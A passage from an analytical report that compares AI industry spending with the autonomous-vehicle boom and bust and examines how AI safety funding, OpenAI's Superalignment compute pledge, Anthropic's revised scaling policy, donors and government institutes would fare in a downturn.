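Wachter and Wachter also use spending this way, but with an explicit model. They ask how large an AI-driven productivity boom would have to be to justify the rise in investment that forecasters expect through 2027. This is a good way to find out what companies must believe if they are spending sensibly, but it is weak evidence that they are right. The same method applied to carmakers in 2017 would have implied that a large robotaxi market was close, because carmakers were spending as if it were. Wachter and Wachter note that the technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

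A valuation may provide little information about timing. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would be worth $1.27 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. A badly wrong forecast would therefore lower his estimate by only 11%, less than the difference between many analysts' valuations of the same company.

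### Forecasts by companies that are raising money

AV executives announced several of their boldest dates while they were selling shares. OpenAI's recent revenue figures raise a similar worry. In October it reported annualised revenue, an estimate of what it would earn in a year, of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The July presentation that raised OpenAI's computing bill to $856 billion also lowered its forecast of cash use to $278 billion. The two changes are consistent only if OpenAI expected more revenue or lower costs elsewhere, so the lower cash figure depended on the kind of revenue forecast it later had to cut.

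Anthropic's projections, by contrast, have been too low. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. The actual profit was $974 million. Outside analysts' estimates were also too low. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a typical group of Anthropic's customers was spending 140% of what it had spent a year earlier, with an upper limit of 170%. Anthropic's filing gave about 900%. The definitions may differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

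Unlike a speech by Elon Musk, the filing is a prospectus, and American law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, so they have reason to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic wrote that it could not promise its revenue would grow at all. AV companies that listed on stock markets in 2021 had to make similar disclosures, and their shareholders still lost most of their money, so a careful prospectus does not stop investors from paying too much. A forecaster can trust Anthropic's figures for past revenue and signed contracts, which Ford and Cruise could not offer as evidence. Forecasters should still discount what any company raising money predicts about its future.

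### Evidence that AI differs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its revenue a year earlier, and no AV company has come close to that. This growth directly affects the risk of a bust, because revenue now covers almost all of Anthropic's current costs, including developing new models, though not yet the data centres it has ordered.

The cost of using AI has also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Robotaxis have had no similar drop in cost, since each ride still needs a car, electricity, cleaning and some of the remote staff's time.

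Cheaper AI helps customers more reliably than it helps AI companies. If the price of a task falls 13-fold, customers have to buy 13 times as many tasks for revenue to stay the same. So far they have bought more than enough. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. A competitor that offers a similar model for less could reduce growth by more than that.

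Progress in training has sped up too. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and data, would suggest a slowdown.

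This weakens the assumption that algorithms improve in a fixed proportion to computing power. If OpenAI found better training methods faster than its computing power grew, flat spending would cause a shorter delay than the 9.7 years in the pessimistic calculation above. But computing power also grew rapidly in 2026, so the record can't show how OpenAI would have done without that growth. The record also covers only one company and one kind of text.

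Technical progress on AVs continued through the bust because Alphabet kept paying for it. The equivalent for AI would be a company with enough revenue or a rich enough parent to keep training new models while others stopped. Google is in that position, and Anthropic may be.

### The dispute over a bubble

By autumn 2026, many analysts agreed that funding for AI had become harder to find, though they disagreed about how large the AI market would eventually be and whether this meant a bubble was bursting.

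Those who fear a bubble argue that the equipment will cost more than it earns. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects this, as the consultancy Bain had earlier. Gartner's warning and a downgrade by Barclays sent data centre companies' shares down sharply in mid-October, according to Kobie (2026), in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. In June, CBS News had asked in *Big Tech is all in on AI* (2026) what would happen if consumers refused to pay. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among technology companies would spread, because their borrowing can raise costs for other businesses and their shares make up so much of the market.

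The other side points to customers who can't get enough computing power. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the companies renting out AI chips have customers lined up for years, even as Wall Street trims its forecasts. Anthropic's accounts support this, showing that it paid a high premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. Others accept that spending will slow and think that would help. A Wall Street analyst quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) called the constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Most analysts in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026) took a similar view of the Nasdaq's worst July in 20 years, and technology shares had recovered by mid-August. Parekh expects companies to build the planned data centres, only more slowly.

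Full data centres are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they seem, because in 2026 an AI company could rent capacity with money from investors, some of whom own the data centres. That demand would vanish if the funding stopped. Revenue from customers outside the industry is a better test. PitchBook estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which partly answers CBS News's worry about consumers.

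The disagreement is mostly about timing. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, customers would have to pay about $166 billion a year to cover its cost, before electricity, staff or profit. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $108 billion a year, and only part of that went to the owners of data centres. Other uses, from advertising to ordinary cloud computing, also help to pay for the equipment. Two more quarters of 47% growth would bring Anthropic's rate alone to about $146 billion a year, but if growth slowed to 10% a quarter, the rate would reach only about $82 billion over the same period.

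Investors could lose heavily even if AI becomes as useful as its makers expect. A chip loses value quickly as better ones appear, so an owner whose customers arrive three years late may never recover its cost. That would be closer to the experience of people who bought Waymo at its 2018 valuation than to that of Argo AI's investors. Waymo's cars worked, but those buyers had paid too much given how long they had to wait.

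## Safety spending in frontier AI when money or competition tightens

The investigators of the Uber and Cruise accidents never learned what either company spent on safety, and outsiders know little more about AI companies. The leading developers don't publish comparable yearly figures for safety budgets or staff. Such figures would also be open to argument, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The most visible safety spending is the money donors give to researchers outside the companies.

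### What donors give

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) how much each large donor gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
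| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | – |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none of them large AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Various |

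The rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some grants appear twice, where one funder passes money through another, and because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its "AI resilience" grants by November 2026. Even if every forecast comes true, donors will give about $1 for every $450 that the five largest technology spenders plan to put into data centres and other equipment this year.

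A company could outspend all these donors without telling anyone. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and 4% of that would exceed all the grants in the table combined. Companies' internal decisions therefore matter more than donors' decisions, and the best evidence about the companies' decisions comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

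In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later OpenAI closed the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount.

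The pledge had no agreed meaning. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. The words "to date" also mattered, because they tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had used that amount in the first year and its computing power had then grown 3.1-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of effective compute, the pledge would have quickly shrunk as a share of the company's total.

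| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise under the second reading while giving the team a negligible share of its computers by 2027. According to Kahn's sources, it didn't do even that. The team got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

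Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. The team then had no one senior enough to argue for it. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, and some feared losing shares in the company, which had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

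The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, roughly 3% of the 770 or so OpenAI employed in late 2023, though other teams also worked on safety. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, and Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would concentrate on testing models under development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said researchers would do better inside the wider research group than "cloistered". That is possible, since people can influence a product more easily when they work beside its builders. But the reorganization also removed the only team whose budget outsiders could have checked against a public number. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

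OpenAI wasn't running out of money when this happened. Chips were scarce, and any that the team used were unavailable for building or running products. Uber similarly cut the operators in each test car from two to one during a boom, which let it do more with what it had. There is no comparable record of how an AI company treats its safety teams when it runs short of cash, because no leading developer has yet had to make deep cuts.

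### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the protections a model at each level would need. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer includes the commitment to pause.

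Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the protections it had planned were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against theft by governments as "currently not possible".

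Competition was behind all of this. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This evidence is more direct than anything in the AV record, because Anthropic itself named its rivals as a reason for weakening a safety commitment, while AV investigators had to infer the effect of competition from events. Anthropic was not short of money either, since it made an operating profit in the following quarter.

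Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that admits a high risk and explains why the company is going ahead to attract much less attention than a broken promise to pause, which would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also worry that companies that copied the old policy will now weaken their own. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

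Williams and Freund still viewed the new policy fairly favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. A company that must pause on reaching a threshold also has a reason to deny having reached it. Anthropic kept all its existing protections and added a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. But it calls the goals "nonbinding" and assesses its own progress.

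The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens promises about the future. It isn't evidence that Anthropic spent less on safety in 2026, and the company may well have spent more, because its revenue was growing so fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus for investors as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. A prospectus is a sales document, but shareholders may hold the company to it.

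### Donors whose wealth is in AI shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at November's share sale price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic designed the fund so that its stake increases as the company grows. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities.

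Very little of this money has reached anyone yet, and AI safety will get only some of it. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The people who made pledges also care about global health, poverty and animals, and a historian of philanthropy told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and reduces it in steps to account for how much donors can sell, how quickly they pay out and which causes they choose. If, for illustration, the founders' $112 billion paid out 5% a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, about as much as all the donors in the table gave in 2025.

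That income would depend on one company's share price. A funder with $10 billion, 80% of it in AI shares, that gives away 5% of its assets each year would give $500 million. If AI shares fell by 70% and its other investments held steady, the $8 billion in shares would become $2.4 billion and the fund would be worth $4.4 billion. Its yearly grants would fall to $220 million, a drop of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

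| Share of the fund in AI companies | Budget after a 70% fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 million | 70% |
| 80% | $220 million | 56% |
| 50% | $325 million | 35% |
| 20% | $430 million | 14% |

The 80% fund would have to grow by 127% to return to its old size. It could keep giving $500 million a year in the meantime, but that would be more than 11% of its assets annually, and without investment returns the fund would run out in under nine years. A 70% fall is plausible, since the listed driverless-truck companies fell further in 2022. AI companies have far more revenue than those companies did, so an equally steep fall is less likely, but still possible.

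Current donors' wealth depends on AI to different degrees. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. They have another link to AI if they still own many shares in Meta, one of the five big spenders on data centres. Coefficient was expected to supply more than half of the 2026 total, so its donors' investments matter more than all the other donors' combined.

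### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large donor abruptly, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 to pay for work on AI risk, pandemics and other long-term problems. It said it would give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made about 260 grants and investments worth roughly $130 million.

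On 10 November 2022 the fund's entire staff resigned, saying it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Researchers who had left jobs or hired people because of these promises all had to look for other money at once. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from people who had lost their grants, but it also paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how far its own money would have to stretch. The pause meant that the collapse also affected groups that had never taken money from FTX.

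Some groups also had to return money they had already received. Because Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits, FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover his gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A fall in AI shares would be less violent than FTX's collapse. It would take months instead of days, leave donors with some money, and give no one a claim on grants already paid. But it could be worse in other ways, because it would hit the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and thousands of employees together, whereas FTX was one donor. No donor of similar size outside technology is ready to replace them. The head of an animal-welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.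 Yet AI safety still seemed to do so three years after FTX, when Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the field's grants in Manifund's 2025 figures.

### Government institutes

Governments can renew their funding for AI safety even if Anthropic's share price falls. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the team that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Even the British figure is much smaller than what one large donor now expects to give in a year.

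Public budgets depend on politics instead. Both institutes opened with "safety" in their names, and their governments removed the word in 2025. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic cited governments' shift in priorities from safety to competitiveness and growth as one reason for changing its policy. A recession caused by an AI bust would also reduce tax revenue, and a small research institute's budget is easy to cut.

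AI companies also pay for some of this public work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge is large compared with the institute's starting budget, but it would be among the easiest for Nvidia to reconsider if its sales collapsed. In the United States, a joint programme of two government research agencies and the American institute offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI.

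### Whether a downturn would make AI safer

Some people would welcome a bust. If investors stopped paying for ever-larger models, companies would have less reason to rush, and regulators could catch up with the technology. Engineers who lost their jobs might move into safety research. A downturn could even restore some commitments. Under its new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger protections if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, which it might gain if a slump hurt its rivals more.

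The argument has some force, since the earlier estimate implies that halving AI spending for a year would delay effective compute by seven to 14 months, and safety researchers could use that time. But AI companies would keep their chips, while safety groups spend most of their money on salaries and have little left to work with when their grants stop. A 56% cut in grants could do lasting damage to safety research outside the companies, while the delay would last about a year.

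The AV slump offers little evidence that the strongest companies slow down when funding tightens. Cruise and Waymo both pushed ahead in 2023, when funding was near its lowest, because their wealthy parent companies kept paying. Google could likewise keep funding AI through a slump. The AV slump left Waymo with fewer competitors, which may have relieved some pressure, but Waymo kept launching in new cities.

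It isn't clear that the people who lost AV jobs moved into safety work. Cruise's engineers went to driver assistance, and some AV founders moved to other kinds of robots. In an AI slump, safety groups might recruit more of the people who lose their jobs, because their skills are closer to safety work and donors already pay people to switch. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. But this would depend on donors continuing to fund such moves during the slump.

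Regulators used the slump to work on rules, but it ended before they finished. California's new rules came two and a half years after Cruise's accident and nearly two years after investors returned. A government that waited for an AI bust to start writing rules would probably not finish them until the next boom.

### Ways to protect safety work

The simplest protection is to reserve a fixed share of a company's budget for safety, and OpenAI's pledge is the main test of this approach. It failed because OpenAI did not define the pledge or publish an account of it, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic make a more modest promise, committing a minimum number of staff or amount of investment to its published safety goals. They think this would cost little. A percentage keeps product spending from crowding out safety work, but the amount shrinks with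 the budget in a slump. A fixed sum holds up in a slump but becomes trivial after a few years of growth. A company could promise whichever was larger, but none of the leading developers has done so.

Outside evaluators can notice when a safety team has too few people to do its job, though they can't set its budget. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The AV investigations suggest that independence matters, since federal investigators examined Uber's safety staffing but the law firm that Cruise hired did not examine Cruise's. Both inquiries came after someone had been hurt, so they show what outsiders can find but not how often they would prevent an accident.

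Evaluators also need income that doesn't come from the companies they examine. Leading developers set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund named no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down, even though 2026 has been those developers' most prosperous year. Astralis avoids depending on the companies by refusing money from large AI companies and their employees.

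Companies can abandon voluntary safety commitments more easily than legal requirements. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic must still comply despite its change of policy. Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's new risk reports with the quarterly ones that California's law, SB 53, already requires. But these laws mostly require disclosure, so a company could cut its safety staff and still comply if it described the result accurately. Cruise's experience suggests that a stronger law would require a permit that regulators could revoke. Losing its permit cost Cruise far more than all its fines, and AI developers in the United States have no such permit to lose.

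Anthropic also relies on its legal structure to protect safety spending. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' profits against its declared purpose and the interests of people affected by its work. A trust whose members have no financial interest elects most of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This structure would make it harder for shareholders to demand what General Motors did when it bought back shares and closed Cruise. But it works only as long as the founders and trustees want to protect safety spending, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Neither the founders nor the trustees have yet faced a year in which Anthropic had to choose between paying its suppliers and paying its researchers.

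The most direct way for donors to protect their budgets is to sell some of their AI shares while prices are high. The table of losses shows how much this helps. But if AI shares doubled, a fund with 80% of its money in them could give $900 million a year, while one with 20% could give only $600 million. This is a serious objection for donors who believe that AI safety needs the most money when AI is advancing fastest. Employees who can't yet sell, and founders who want to keep control, may have little choice but to hold their shares anyway.

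Having several funders protects a safety group if one withdraws, but less so if their wealth depends on the same industry. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research organisation that raised its 2025 money from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a university centre and the AI Safety Fund. Several of these donors made their fortunes in technology, so a general fall in technology shares would reduce what most of them could give. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it normally donates the shares, and with them the investment risk, to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants don't depend on the company's success.

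A funder that can't sell its assets can still cut its grants more gradually. If the $10 billion fund based each year's grants on the average value of its assets over three years, its budget after the crash would fall from $500 million to about $407 million, then $313 million, and reach $220 million only in the third year. The fund would shrink slightly faster, but its grantees would have two years to find other money. Paying several years of a grant in advance also gives an individual grantee more time. After FTX failed, promises of future grants were worthless, but money that grantees had already received was still useful unless it had come from fraud.
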